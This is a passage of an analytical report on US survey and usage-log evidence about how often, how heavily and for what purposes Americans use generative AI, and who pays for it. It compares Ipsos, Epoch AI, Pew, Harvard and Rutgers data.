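Only figures from the same question can show a trend. Reading the whole table as a single series would give the false impression that daily use collapsed in the spring and had still not recovered by August. On NORC's question, daily personal use rose from 14% in April 2025 to 19% in August and 21% in November. That is a gain of 7 points in seven months, compared with Epoch AI's 11 points in four or five. Growth may have sped up in 2026. It is also possible that many people were already using AI four or five days a week in March, which NORC counts as daily use, and then crossed Epoch AI's higher threshold at about the same time.

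Records of actual use don't rely on memory, so they could show how accurately people report the number of days they use AI. Epoch AI has collected the ChatGPT histories of 5,000 members of polling company YouGov's US panel, covering December 2022 to December 2025. But these histories cover only one service and stop two months before the March survey. They also include only people who used ChatGPT in 2026 and agreed to share their history, so anyone who tried it in 2023 and gave up is missing. This would make growth in the number of users look steeper than it was.

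### The Ipsos Consumer Tracker

Ipsos' *Generative AI use is getting more mainstream in America* describes frequent use as flat between November 2025 and spring 2026, which seems at first to contradict the rapid growth. It uses data from the Ipsos Consumer Tracker, a regular poll on culture and the economy. In both rounds, just under six in ten people familiar with AI tools said they used them "often" or "sometimes".

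The combined share who used AI tools "often" or "sometimes" stayed flat, but the share who used them "often" rose from 17% to 24%, and the share who never used them fell from 26% to 17%. If all these percentages have the same base, "sometimes" must have fallen by about 7 points and "rarely" must have risen by about 9. The simplest explanation is that some occasional users became frequent users, which left the combined share unchanged, while people who had never used AI began to try it.

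The published figure probably also understates growth, because it covers only adults familiar with AI tools and more people are hearing about AI. As an invented example, suppose the share of adults familiar with the tools rose from 70% to 80% over the winter, and 58% of them used the tools often or sometimes in both polls. Those users would then have grown from 41% to 46% of all adults, while the published figure stayed at 58%.

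Ipsos also updated the examples in the question to include tools such as Copilot and Gemini, which may have reminded some people of products they had used and so reduced the number of "never" answers. It is less clear why new examples would make more people say "often". With about 1,000 respondents in each poll, chance could change the share answering "often" by about 3.5 points, so it would not explain a rise of 7 points. But one person may use "often" to mean twice a week and another twenty times a day, and a person's standard for "often" may change as colleagues start using AI more.

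The tracker is therefore consistent with growing near-daily use, but it is weak evidence for the rise Edelman found because the two periods barely overlap. The tracker's comparison runs from November to the spring, and Edelman's starts in March.

### The October wave and its new scale

Ipsos interviewed 2,015 adults on October 9–11, 2026, for the first wave of Epoch AI's monthly tracker. Epoch AI plans to ask the same core questions every month. Its earlier readings were few and scattered, so the tracker should make it much easier to see whether growth in AI use is steady or comes in jumps.

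However, the new tracker can't extend the March and August series because its scale stops at "5 or more days". The top group in October includes people who use AI from Monday to Friday, whom Ipsos put in the middle group in March. The top answer would therefore have become more common even if nobody had changed their habits.

Nobody can correct for this, because the March respondents chose a range instead of giving an exact number of days. The share of adults who used AI on five or more days in March could be anywhere from 8%, if nobody in the middle group used it on exactly five, to about 33%, if everyone in that group did. An October result within that range could mean that use had not changed since March, and only a result clearly above 33% would show growth. The comparison with August has the same problem, because the 19% who used AI on six or seven days then are only the minimum for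 five or more.

The new threshold of five days a week is a natural one for people who use AI mainly at work. The old scale grouped someone who used AI every working day with someone who asked one question on each of two days. The new wording, "past 7 days", is also clearer than "last week", which a person answering on a Tuesday in March could have taken to mean either the previous Monday to Sunday or the seven days just past. But the new scale no longer separates people who use AI every day from those who stop for the weekend. If Epoch AI had asked for the exact number of days, it could have reported both thresholds and continued the old series.

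The tracker has about 2,000 respondents a month, too few to detect small changes. If about a quarter of adults give the top answer, chance could move the result by up to 2.7 points from one month to the next, at 95% confidence. Near-daily use grew by 2 to 3 points a month from March to August, so even at that pace it might take two months to distinguish growth from chance.

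## Light and heavy use on the busiest day

The number of days someone uses AI is a poor measure of how much they do with it on those days. Ipsos also asked weekly AI users to think of "the day you used an AI service the most last week" and choose one of three answers to "how much did you use it?" This question produced the survey's best-known figures.

| Level of use | Answer as worded | Share of weekly AI users | Share of all adults |
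|---|---|---|---|
| Light | "A little (Used for one or two quick tasks)" | 62% | about 31% |
| Moderate | "A moderate amount (Used multiple times during the day)" | 32% | about 16% |
| Heavy | "A lot (Used repeatedly or relied on it heavily throughout the day)" | 6% | about 3% |

*AI has replaced work for 20% of full-time employees in the U.S*, NBC News Clone's copy of an NBC News story, gives the share of light users as 62.5%. The extra half-point could come from rounding or from Epoch AI's removal of people who claimed to use the fictitious service, and it is well within the 90% interval of about 2.5 points either way. The story's phrase "most people (62.5%)" is more likely to mislead, because it refers to AI users, and light users are under a third of all adults. About four in five adults either used no AI that week or never went beyond one or two quick tasks in a day.

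The question is about the busiest day, so someone who chose the first answer did at most two quick tasks on any day and at most 14 in the week. For the 34% of weekly users who used AI on only one day, the answer covers their whole week's use.

For the same reason, the 6% is a maximum. Someone who used AI all Tuesday to finish a report and not at all for the rest of the week still counts as a heavy user. If every heavy user had just one heavy day, about 0.4% of adults used AI heavily on an average day that week. That share would reach 3% only if every heavy user used it heavily on all seven days.

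### What the three answers measure

The answers measure different things. "A little" refers to the number of tasks and specifies that they were quick. "A moderate amount" refers to how many times a person turned to AI during the day, and "a lot" refers to either using it repeatedly or relying on it heavily. Most people can probably still place themselves because the labels are in the right order regardless of the descriptions in brackets, but some kinds of use fit the answers badly.

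A programmer who gives an AI agent one job and leaves it to work from nine until three could fit either the first answer or the third. The programmer used AI only once, for one task, but the task wasn't quick, and the programmer relied on AI for most of the day. This ambiguity can't have affected many answers in March, when only 9% of weekly users had ever used an agent. It will matter more as agents spread, because people will be able to hand over more work in fewer requests. They would then appear to be using AI less on a scale that mostly counts requests.

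Someone who asks AI twenty trivial questions in a day, such as how long to boil an egg or who played the villain in a film, would be literally correct to say they used it "a lot", even though the day would have gone much the same without it.

In the opposite case, a person asks ChatGPT once whether a chest pain needs a doctor and stays at home because of the answer. This counts as light use because it is one quick task, even though the decision could have serious consequences.

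The scale mostly measures how often people turn to AI within a day. It is a poor guide to how much work the AI does and almost no guide to how much depends on the result. The 62% figure is the most reliable of the three because people can remember and count "one or two quick tasks". The line between "multiple times" and "repeatedly" is much vaguer. If a quarter of the moderate users had chosen "repeatedly", heavy users would have been 14% of weekly users instead of 6%.

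Pew Research Center's February survey provides a rough check on the upper part of the scale. It found that 16% of adults said they used chatbots at least several times a day, while 19% of adults in the March survey were moderate or heavy users on their busiest day. Pew's figure is lower, as expected, because anyone who normally uses a chatbot several times a day should also do so on their busiest day. The two surveys' results are much closer here than on daily use, where Pew's figure was three times as high. Perhaps many of the people who told Pew "several times a day" were describing a typical day when they used AI, and also had days when they didn't.

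### Heavy days and frequent days

Ipsos published separate totals for how heavily people used AI and on how many days they used it. The topline has no table showing how many near-daily users were also heavy users, but the totals put some limits on that number.

Among weekly users, 16% were near-daily users and 6% were heavy users. Even if every heavy user was also a near-daily user, at least about six in ten near-daily users were not heavy users.

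Light users made up 62% of weekly users, but only 34% of weekly users used AI on just one day. So at least 28% of weekly users used AI on two or more days without ever going beyond one or two quick tasks in a day. These light users also fit the description in the Ipsos (2026) press release of people who turn to AI several times a week.

The later growth in near-daily use, from 8% of adults in March to 19% in August, therefore doesn't show whether use became heavier or lighter.

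Epoch AI offers the individual responses for download, so anyone can cross-tabulate the two questions. The result would be imprecise for heavy users because the survey included only about 62 of them. If half of them were near-daily users, the 90% interval would run from about 40% to 60%.

### Counting messages

Epoch AI had tried a more concrete measure in an earlier poll, which Blue Rose Research conducted from November 25 to December 3, 2025. Epoch AI asked weekly users how many messages they had sent to AI chatbots over the last seven days, across all the services they used, with the instruction "Count each time you typed something and hit send." The answer options were 0, 1–2, 3–10, 11–50 and "50+".

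A message is a clearer unit than a "quick task". The 0-message option also identifies people who used AI without typing anything to it, including those who only read a summary above their search results. The busiest-day question counts these people as light users, if they answer it.

Hardly anyone knows whether they sent 40 messages last week or 60. Epoch AI also attached a description to most of the options, such as "regular use" for 11–50 messages and "heavy use" for 50 or more. Respondents who couldn't remember a number could pick the description that matched how they saw themselves, which brings back much of the vagueness that counting was supposed to remove. The ranges also overlap, so someone who sent exactly 50 messages could choose either of the top two answers.

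The top answer starts at about seven messages a day, which one conversation about a holiday itinerary could easily reach. A person who sends 400 messages a day gives the same answer. The scale is therefore better at distinguishing between light users than at measuring how many messages the heaviest users send.

Answers on this scale don't correspond to the March categories of light, moderate and heavy use. Someone who did two quick tasks every day, at three messages each, would have sent 42 messages in a week, which is light use on the March scale and "regular use" on the earlier one. Epoch AI also weighted the Blue Rose results to registered voters, while the March results represent all adults. The message counts from late 2025 therefore can't serve as the starting point of a trend.

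One question in the Blue Rose questionnaire asked how often in the past week the model had spent more than a minute thinking before it answered. Models that reason at length use far more computing per message, so two people who send the same number of messages can use very different amounts of computing. At the time, only a small fraction of users regularly used these modes, according to Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025).

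### Counting hours

Harvard University's GenAI Adoption Tracker measures AI use at work in hours. Its data come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which began online in 2020 to track the labor market during the pandemic and has included questions about generative AI since August 2024. *Generative AI in the Labor Market* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2025) describes quarterly waves of about 5,000 people, each of whom spends around ten minutes on the questions. The researchers copy core parts of the Current Population Survey, the government's main survey of employment, to check whether their respondents' jobs and working hours resemble the country's. The tracker now combines nine surveys with more than 40,000 respondents.

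In August 2026, Harvard University estimated that people used generative AI in 5.3% of all work hours and that it saved 2.1% of all work hours. Workers who use it saved about two hours in a forty-hour week from about five hours of use, or roughly 24 minutes per hour of use.

Five hours a week is an hour every working day, which sounds like much more than one or two quick tasks. Growth between March and August probably explains some of the difference. The two surveys also describe different people. Only about 36% of the weekly users in March were employed people who used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes. Since 38% of weekly users were moderate or heavy users, the results would not conflict if these two groups were largely the same people.

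An average can also be far from what most people do. If 80% of those who use AI at work spent two hours a week on it and the other 20% spent 17 hours, the average would be five hours, the same as if everyone spent five.

### What usage logs show

Logs record what people did, so they don't depend on memory. In mid-2025, more than 700 million weekly users sent ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of research by Harvard, Duke and OpenAI. That is an average of about 25 messages a week per user. Epoch AI reported that ChatGPT users spent an average of 17 minutes a day in the app in November 2025, about 6% more than in March. Gemini users spent about 11 minutes, more than twice as long as in March.

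These averages can be consistent with the survey, in which most users did one or two quick tasks on their busiest day, if a minority of users send many more messages than the rest. If 62% of users sent 10 messages a week, the other 38% would need to send about 50 each, which isn't an extraordinary number, to produce an average of 25. The comparison is loose, though, because the logs cover the whole world in 2025 and the survey covers Americans in 2026.

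The average is much lower in a large panel of American ChatGPT users. Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million conversations that 65,689 adults held between July 2025 and June 2026, an average of 52 per person, or one a week. Part of the difference arises because a conversation can contain many messages. OpenAI's average also includes only people who were active in a given week, while the Rutgers average is taken over the whole year and includes even panelists who used ChatGPT only in October.

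The Rutgers results also provide indirect evidence that people use ChatGPT unevenly. About 7.8% of the conversations involved politics, government or law. If everyone had held 52 conversations and been equally likely to bring up politics in each, more than 98% of the panel would have had at least one political conversation during the year. Only 47% did, about the share expected if each person had held eight conversations. Health was the main subject of 10.2% of conversations, and 49% of people had at least one that touched on it. The same calculation gives about six conversations each.

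Some people never discuss politics with a chatbot however much they use it, and some ask about the same illness every week, so this calculation can't establish how many conversations the typical panelist held. But it gives nearly the same answer for two quite different subjects, and that answer is far below 52, so a minority of the panel probably held most of the conversations. The panel is opt-in, and people willing to share a year of conversations may not be typical.

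Researchers could use the ChatGPT histories that Epoch AI collected from 5,000 YouGov panelists to measure this concentration directly. The histories record each person's activity, so they should show what share of all activity comes from the most active tenth of users. They may also show how each person's busiest day of the week compares with their other days, and therefore how much the busiest-day question overstates ordinary use. The main weakness is that all the panelists volunteered their histories. People who use ChatGPT for confidential work have a good reason to refuse, and some of them are likely to be heavy users.

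All of these ChatGPT logs leave out other services, so they can understate how heavily someone uses AI. In March, 38% of weekly AI users had not used ChatGPT that week. Someone who asks ChatGPT one question a day and spends the afternoon programming with Claude looks like a light user in ChatGPT's records. Data on a single service can also miss part of its use. From November 2024 to November 2025, ChatGPT's web traffic grew about 1.5-fold while its weekly users roughly tripled. Epoch AI suggests that people were moving from the website to the app, which the traffic data didn't cover.

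Logs also differ from surveys on what people use AI for. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found that measures built from chat logs tend to put too many conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. For example, a nurse's request to reword a note about a patient might be filed under editing text. In a thesis at Delft University of Technology, Voncken (2025) compared a short survey with ChatGPT histories that volunteers donated, and concluded that surveys and logs "capture different parts" of everyday use. Voncken didn't link anyone's answers to their own history, so the comparison can't show how accurately individuals report their use, which remains the main gap in the evidence on self-reports.

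### Shallow adoption or a few heavy users

The busiest-day figures support two accounts of AI use in the United States. The first is that half the country uses AI in a given week, but mostly for a few small tasks. The second is that a small group, hidden by the averages, uses AI so much, or with such large effects, that its use matters more than everyone else's combined.

The survey is good evidence for the first account. Epoch AI had reached a similar view in December 2025, when it described most people as using AI as an enhanced search engine and writing aid. Bick and colleagues also call adoption at work "widespread but shallow", by which they mean that workers use generative AI in many occupations and tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that at least one in five workers used it in 80% of occupations and 40% of job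 tasks. These figures describe how many workers use AI for a task, while the busiest-day question is about how much each person uses it. If 40% of workers in an occupation relied on AI all day, adoption there would be shallow by Bick and colleagues' definition, even though those workers would be heavy users in the survey.

The same research also supports the second account. Some workers systematically use AI for more tasks than others who do similar work, so the kind of job can't explain all the differences. The economists conclude that understanding who adopts AI may matter as much as understanding which tasks it helps with.

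The survey's top answer, "a lot", can cover very different amounts of use. OpenAI's researchers are an extreme case. Epoch AI found that their coding-agent use, valued at the prices developers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. At that pace, use grows 32-fold in five months, but a researcher who was already a heavy user at the start would choose "a lot" both times.

Heavy users' share of total use depends on how much each of them does, which Ipsos didn't ask. The table illustrates this for the busiest day using several possible averages for heavy users, assuming that light users did 1.5 tasks on average and moderate users did five.

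| Tasks per heavy user | Heavy users' share of all tasks | Light users' share of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 30% |
| 20 | 32% | 25% |
| 50 | 54% | 17% |

If they did 50 tasks each, 6% of users would account for more than half of all AI tasks on people's busiest days. Fifty tasks is a lot for one person, but not for someone running several coding agents. Computing use would probably be even more concentrated than the number of tasks. Epoch AI wrote in December 2025 that it didn't know how much of the text ChatGPT processed came from a small fraction of "power users".

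The March data show that most users were light users, and sampling error is too small to change that result. The definition of a user matters more, but even if people who only read search summaries are excluded, about half or more of the remaining users were light users. In that sense, adoption was shallow in March 2026. That may change, since OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for a wider range of tasks over time. However, OpenAI has an interest in that conclusion, and its data cover individual plans worldwide.

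The survey can't establish whether a small group accounts for most of the use. The Rutgers figures make it likely that use is highly concentrated, at least for ChatGPT. To measure this properly, researchers would have to ask people the busiest-day question, collect their histories from every AI service they use, and compare the answers with the records for the same week.

It is harder to tell whether heavy users' activity is also the most valuable, because neither tasks nor messages measure value. The tracker's estimate of time saved comes closest, but Harvard University publishes it as an average for all workers. A breakdown by hours of use would show whether the people who spend the most time with AI also save the most, or whether much of the benefit comes from quick tasks done by millions of light users.

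## What people use AI for

Ipsos asked weekly AI users, "Have you ever used an AI service for any of the following tasks?" and went through nine purposes one at a time. The answers give more detail than the term "quick task," which could mean anything from checking a film's running time to rewriting a job application.

| Purpose | Share of weekly AI users | Share of all adults, at least |
|---|---|---|
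| Looking up information or getting recommendations | 80% | 40% |
| Writing or editing text | 59% | 30% |
| Advice or learning | 55% | 28% |
| Brainstorming or generating ideas | 53% | 27% |
| Creating or editing images | 44% | 22% |
| Summarizing or analyzing a long document or webpage | 41% | 21% |
| Technical work | 37% | 19% |
| Personal reflection or chatting for fun | 26% | 13% |
| Friendship or companionship | 10% | 5% |

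The shares of weekly users who had tried AI for each of the nine purposes add up to 405%, so the average weekly user had tried it for about four of them. Gaps of two or three points, such as the one between advice and brainstorming, are too small to show which use is more common.

Some categories are broader than they sound. Technical work included "math" as well as data analysis and programming, so a parent who used ChatGPT to check a child's fractions would count toward the 37%. Ipsos shortened this item to "data analysis or programming" in its press release, which makes the group sound more specialized than it is. The categories also overlap, so someone who asked how to descale a kettle could reasonably say yes to looking up information, advice, or both.

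The 10% who reported using AI for companionship are about 103 people. If all 25 respondents who claimed to subscribe to the fictitious service were among them, removing those 25 would lower the figure to just under 8%. The survey could also undercount companionship, because some people won't admit to a friendship with a chatbot even on an anonymous form. Only 1% of adults had used Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, in the survey week, so most of the people who reported companionship had probably found it in a general product such as ChatGPT.

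### Why "ever" doesn't measure how people divide their use

Ipsos asked weekly users what they had ever used AI for, so the percentages measure how many of them have used it for each purpose, not how much of their use each purpose takes up. A weekly user who made one image in 2024 counts towards the 44% for images the same as a designer who makes forty a day.

The share of people who use AI for a task can differ greatly from that task's share of messages. Suppose 100 people send a chatbot 100,000 messages in a year. Eighty of them ask it for a recipe twice, which makes 160 messages, or 0.16% of the total. Ten are programmers who each send 20 messages about code on 250 working days, which makes 50,000 messages, or half the total. A survey with Ipsos' wording would show 80% for recipes and 10% for programming, although programming produced about 300 times as many messages.

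The Rutgers University figures on health show a milder form of the same effect. About half the panel had brought up health, but it was the main subject in only a tenth of conversations.

Choosing respondents by their use in one week also probably makes the nine percentages higher than they would be among everyone who has ever used AI. Someone who uses AI every day is certain to be in the group, while someone who uses it one day a month has about a one-in-four chance. The group therefore overrepresents frequent users, who have had more opportunities to try things.

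The "ever" wording also tracks change poorly. People who tried AI for a purpose and then stopped would still truthfully answer yes, so the purpose keeps its share. The share among weekly users can fall only if the group's membership changes, for example because many beginners join.

The survey could have avoided most of these problems by asking what people used AI for the last time they used it. Each respondent would then report one recent use, which is easy to remember, and the answers would add up to 100%. Frequent users would still count the same as occasional ones, so the result would describe a typical user's latest task rather than all AI use.

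### Typing, talking and uploading

Ipsos followed the purposes with a checklist: "Which of the following ways have you ever interacted with an AI service?"

| Way of interacting | Share of weekly AI users |
|---|---|
| Typed a question or prompt | 75% |
| Had the AI search the web | 48% |
| Generated an image | 42% |
| Uploaded a file, image or document | 41% |
| Used the AI inside another app | 27% |
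| Had a voice conversation | 15% |

A further 9% had used an AI agent, and 4% ticked "None of the above". The press release reports these answers as present habits (for example, "75% type prompts directly"), but this question also asked what people had ever done.

People usually select fewer items on a checklist than they would say yes to if asked about each one separately. This effect seems to have been small for images. On the checklist, 42% said they had generated an image, while 44% answered yes when asked whether they had created or edited one, a slightly broader category.

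A quarter of weekly users didn't tick typing a prompt, which is odd because that is how most people use a chatbot. AI inside other products could explain much of this, since these users could all be among the 38% of weekly users who hadn't used ChatGPT that week. Some may also not think of a Google search as a prompt. If respondents answered accurately, at least 5% of weekly users looked something up with AI without typing a prompt, because 80% had looked something up and only 75% had typed one.

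Carelessness probably explains some of the missing ticks too. The fictitious service is little help in measuring it, because the careless respondents here would be ticking one box and moving on. The individual responses offer a better test, since a respondent who used ChatGPT that week but ticked neither typing nor voice has probably missed a box. If many of the quarter did this, the 75% is too low, and the figures for the other items on the checklist probably are too.

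### Pew's list of purposes

Two weeks earlier, Pew Research Center had asked 2,605 chatbot users, "Do you ever use artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for the following?" The table shows each answer Gottfried and colleagues reported next to the closest item in the Ipsos survey.

| Purpose in Pew's survey | Chatbot users (Pew) | All adults (Pew) | Nearest item, weekly AI users (Ipsos) |
|---|---|---|---|
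| Searching for information | 86% | 42% | 80% |
| Tasks at work (employed people only) | 63% | 38% | none |
| Fun or entertainment | 51% | 25% | 26% |
| Creating or editing images or videos | 48% | 24% | 44% |
| Medical advice | 42% | 20% | none |
| Diet and fitness information | 40% | 20% | none |
| News | 27% | 13% | none |
| Emotional support or advice | 20% | 10% | none |
| Companionship | 8% | 4% | 10% |

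Pew's shares for information and images are higher than Ipsos', even though Pew's wording, "do you ever use", should exclude people who tried something once. This is possibly because Ipsos' group included people who had used AI only inside other products. As shares of all adults, the two surveys' figures are very close: 42% and 40% for information, 24% and 22% for images, and 4% and 5% for companionship.

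The large gap between the Ipsos and Pew figures for fun is mostly due to different definitions. Ipsos combined "chatting for fun" with personal reflection, a rather different activity. Pew's "fun or entertainment" also covers uses that don't involve chatting, such as making pictures for amusement.

Information ranked first in both surveys and was one of the broadest items on both lists. Pew asked separately about medical advice, diet and news, which all involve looking for information. Ipsos didn't, so someone who had asked AI about a rash could only report it under information or advice. The lower ranks are harder to compare because Pew didn't ask about writing or brainstorming, which ranked second and fourth in the Ipsos survey.

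Pew found that 20% of adults aged 65 and over search for information with a chatbot, compared with 37% of those aged 50 to 64 and about half of those under 50. This gap comes from older people being less likely to use chatbots at all. Only 23% of the oldest group use them, and about 87% of those users search for information, almost exactly the average for all users.

One in five adults under 30 use chatbots for emotional support, or about 30% of the chatbot users in that age group. The share is roughly half that among users aged 30 to 49, so young users seem to use chatbots differently in this respect. Women are slightly more likely than men to use chatbots for emotional support, while men are somewhat more likely to use them for information, work, fun and news.

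### Survey answers and chat logs

Companies that run chatbots can measure how people use them from chat logs instead of surveys. *Measuring what work generative AI does*, a VoxEU column of September 25, 2026, compares the two kinds of evidence. The working paper on the subject by Bick and colleagues, which covers only AI use at work, describes the data and method in full.

The economists used four waves of the Real-Time Population Survey, from August 2025 to May 2026, with nearly 14,000 employed respondents aged 18 to 64. They asked each person's occupation, then showed the ten most important tasks for that occupation according to O\*NET, the US government's database of what each job involves. Respondents ticked the tasks they did, then those for which they regularly used generative AI. "Regularly" is a stricter test than Ipsos' "ever", but the method still counts people rather than messages,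 so each combination of a worker and a task done with AI counts once, however often it happens.

For comparison, they took published data on ChatGPT, Claude and Copilot conversations, which researchers had sorted into the same set of 332 O\*NET tasks. Even with perfect sorting, a task's share of chats would differ from the share of workers who use AI for it. For any two tasks *t* and *s*, the ratio of their shares of chats is

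$$\frac{c_t}{c_s}=\frac{n_t}{n_s}\cdot\frac{\omega_t}{\omega_s}\cdot\frac{a_t}{a_s}$$

Here *c* is a task's share of chats, *n* is the number of chats needed to get help with it once, *ω* is its share of all work, and *a* is the proportion of people doing the task who use AI for it. Suppose two tasks are equally common and half of workers use AI for each. If one takes a single message and the other takes 19, the first will make up 5% of the logs and the second 95%.

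The survey's task shares differed widely from those in the logs. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, their correlation was 0.34 with Claude's logs, 0.11 with ChatGPT's and 0.10 with Copilot's. The logs also differed widely from one another, with correlations between 0.08 and 0.38. The table shows the largest task in each source.

| Task | Survey | ChatGPT | Claude | Copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
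| Editing written materials or documents | 0.1% | 15.1% | 3.7% | 1.6% |
| Designing computer systems or applications | 2.0% | 0.5% | 16.7% | 0.1% |
| Gathering information from physical or electronic sources | 0.5% | 3.5% | 0.7% | 23.2% |
| Directing an organization's operations or activities | 4.1% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

A few tasks like these cause most of the disagreement. For each chatbot, a single task accounts for at least half of the total squared difference from the survey. Comparing the tasks only by rank raises the correlations with the survey to between 0.35 and 0.57.

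Bick and colleagues attribute much of this to the programs that sort chats, which tend to put them in generic categories. O\*NET's tasks usually combine an activity with its purpose in a particular job, while a chat often shows only the activity. Only 2.4% of workers are in occupations for which O\*NET lists editing as a task, because in other occupations editing is part of a larger task, such as preparing a report or drafting a contract.

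This is a good reason not to use chat logs to work out which occupations use AI most, as several studies have done. But the survey's 0.1% is also a poor estimate of how much editing people do with AI. Most workers who edit with ChatGPT couldn't report it, because editing wasn't among the ten tasks they were shown. When earlier waves of the same survey asked about basic activities instead, writing was the most common, which agrees with the ChatGPT logs. David Deming, one of the four economists, also worked on the study of those logs.

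Sorting errors can't be the whole explanation. When the economists merged the 332 tasks into nine broad groups, the survey's correlation rose to 0.58 with ChatGPT and 0.56 with Claude, but reached only 0.20 with Copilot. Differences between the products' users may explain some of the remaining mismatch. The ChatGPT and Claude data also exclude employer-provided accounts, and the researchers who sorted the ChatGPT data counted single messages, while the other two datasets are based on whole conversations.

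The nine purposes in the Ipsos survey are basic activities, so they are closer to the categories that work well for logs than to O\*NET's categories. Information and writing, the top two purposes in the March survey, are also the subjects of the most common tasks in the Copilot and ChatGPT logs. The most common task in the Claude logs is a kind of technical work, which ranks seventh in the survey. Few adults used Claude, so its logs are weak evidence of what most people do with AI.

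Even people with demanding and varied work may use AI mostly for a few activities. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analyzed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academic scientists on a special ChatGPT plan. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's scientific messages. A scientist who had tried ChatGPT once for each of several other activities would say yes to all of them if a survey asked whether they had ever used it for each one.

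Logs are also limited because they record what people typed but not why. In *When Less Is More*, Gong, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied a medical-device company that required about 5,000 employees to send its AI assistant at least 200 queries a month. Many employees stopped almost exactly at the target, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to work. When the company halved the target, queries fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about 90% of the drop. An analyst with only the logs could have mistaken those queries for real demand.

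Google has begun sorting non-work conversations with its AI search and Gemini app by the categories of the American Time Use Survey, a government survey of how people spend their day. This could eventually show whether people use AI more for cooking or for childcare, relative to the time they spend on each. However, Bick and colleagues had to leave Gemini out of their comparison because Google's task-level data on work are not public.

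## Free, self-paid and employer-paid access

Among weekly AI users, free-tier users have no paid subscription, self-paying subscribers buy their own, and others use one provided by their employer. Ipsos grouped schools with employers in the March survey, so a student whose university pays for ChatGPT gave the same answer as an office worker with a company plan.

Ipsos measured self-paid and employer-paid access directly by asking all 2,021 respondents, including those who had used no AI that week, whether they had paid access to each service. It had no matching question about free plans, so free-tier users are the weekly users who reported no paid subscription. They include people who do all their work in the free version of ChatGPT and people who only read an AI summary above their search results.

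### Paid subscriptions by service

The table gives the answers from the Ipsos topline as shares of all adults, next to each service's weekly use.

| Service | Pays personally | Employer or school pays | Not sure | Used it in the past week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 4% | 3% | 6% | 31% |
| Google Gemini | 3% | 3% | 8% | 21% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 5% | 10% | 6% | 11% |
| Claude | 1% | 1% | 4% | 3% |
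| Grok | 1% | 1% | 4% | 5% |
| Perplexity | under 0.5% | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Clarity AI (fictitious) | under 0.5% | 1% | 4% | under 0.5% |

Copilot is the only large service with more people who have paid access than weekly users. About 15% of adults said they had paid access to it, but only 11% had used it that week, so at least a quarter of those with paid access had not used it. By contrast, 31% of adults used ChatGPT weekly and only 7% had paid access, so more than three-quarters of its weekly users reported no paid ChatGPT plan.

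The subscription figures for the smaller services are close to noise. Forty-four respondents claimed to subscribe to Claude, 39 to Grok and 32 to Perplexity, while 25 claimed to subscribe to the product that doesn't exist. If all 25 had also claimed Claude, removing them would cut Claude's count by more than half.

Of the 2,021 respondents, 490 (24% before weighting) named at least one of the six real services, and 314 of them named Copilot. They named 716 subscriptions, about one and a half each, so the columns can't be added up. The share of adults who pay for at least one of the six themselves could be as low as 5%, if everyone who pays for any of them also pays for Copilot, or as high as about 14%, if nobody pays for two. By the same reasoning, between 10% and 19% of adults have at least one paid for by an employer or school.

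The ChatGPT figure is plausible, based on a rough comparison with the company's own numbers. Four percent of about 270 million US adults is nearly 11 million people. Eight months earlier, in July 2025, ChatGPT had 35 million consumer subscribers worldwide, according to Epoch AI.

### What subscribers know about their plans

Ipsos worded the Copilot item as "Microsoft Copilot (incl. as part of Microsoft 365)". Microsoft 365 is the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook, and Epoch AI thinks this bundling explains why Copilot leads paid AI use. The survey counts someone who bought Microsoft 365 just for Word as paying for AI themselves, so the 5% who pay for Copilot themselves are weak evidence that people want to pay for AI.

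Respondents could also be wrong about what their licence includes. An office worker with Word on a company laptop may not know that it comes with an AI assistant, and would answer "I don't have this subscription". Another may see a Copilot button and assume that the employer pays for the full product when the licence covers only a limited version.

The "not sure" answers don't reveal much of this, because people who are confidently wrong don't choose "not sure". Six percent of adults were unsure whether they had paid Copilot access, but 4% were unsure about Clarity AI, so only about 2 percentage points can be attributed to anything particular to Copilot.

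Ipsos then asked subscribers whether they were billed monthly or annually. Among Copilot subscribers, 55% didn't know, compared with 28% for ChatGPT and 31% for Gemini. A likely reason is that about two-thirds of people with paid Copilot access get it through an employer or school and never see a bill. For all three services, the share who didn't know is smaller than the share whose access somebody else pays for.

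The answers about plan names are better evidence of confusion. Copilot subscribers could choose Microsoft 365 Premium (31% did), Microsoft 365 Personal (30%) or "Not sure" (34%). Premium and Personal are both plans for individuals, yet only about a third of subscribers pay for Copilot themselves. Unless many ticked both plans, more than a quarter of subscribers named an individual plan even though their employer or school pays for their access. The list contained no business plan, so they may have picked whatever sounded closest.

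Something similar probably happened with ChatGPT. A quarter of its 165 subscribers said they had ChatGPT Pro, which cost about $200 a month, compared with about $20 for ChatGPT Plus. If a quarter of the 7% of adults who subscribe had Pro, that would be nearly 5 million people paying a total of about $11 billion a year. OpenAI's total worldwide revenue was running at $19 billion a year in mid-December 2025, so the Pro figure is almost certainly far too high. "Pro" sounds like the version a professional would have, and people with a company ChatGPT account again had no accurate answer to choose.

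Epoch AI's late-2025 questionnaire avoided some of these problems. It asked which services people paid for "with your own money" and showed a price beside each plan, so people paying $20 were unlikely to select the $200 plan. However, it listed Microsoft 365 at around $100–130 a month, which is roughly its annual price.

The March survey has very little data on what people pay. Only 78 respondents had a monthly ChatGPT plan and 19 had an annual one, and Ipsos doesn't publish results for groups under 100. The only published result covers 289 people who had a subscription billed neither monthly nor annually, or who didn't know how theirs was billed. Of these, 64% paid nothing for such subscriptions, 24% paid something and 12% weren't sure.

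### Who pays for AI used at work

The claim that workers rely on free AI tools usually comes from one question, in which Ipsos asked work-oriented users whether their employer had supplied the AI they used at work. These 373 users were employed people who had used AI at least as much for work as for personal purposes.

- 33% used a service that their employer paid for or provided.
- 50% used "my own personal subscription, or I used it without a subscription".
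- 11% used both employer-provided and personal services.
- 5% weren't sure, and 1% skipped the question.

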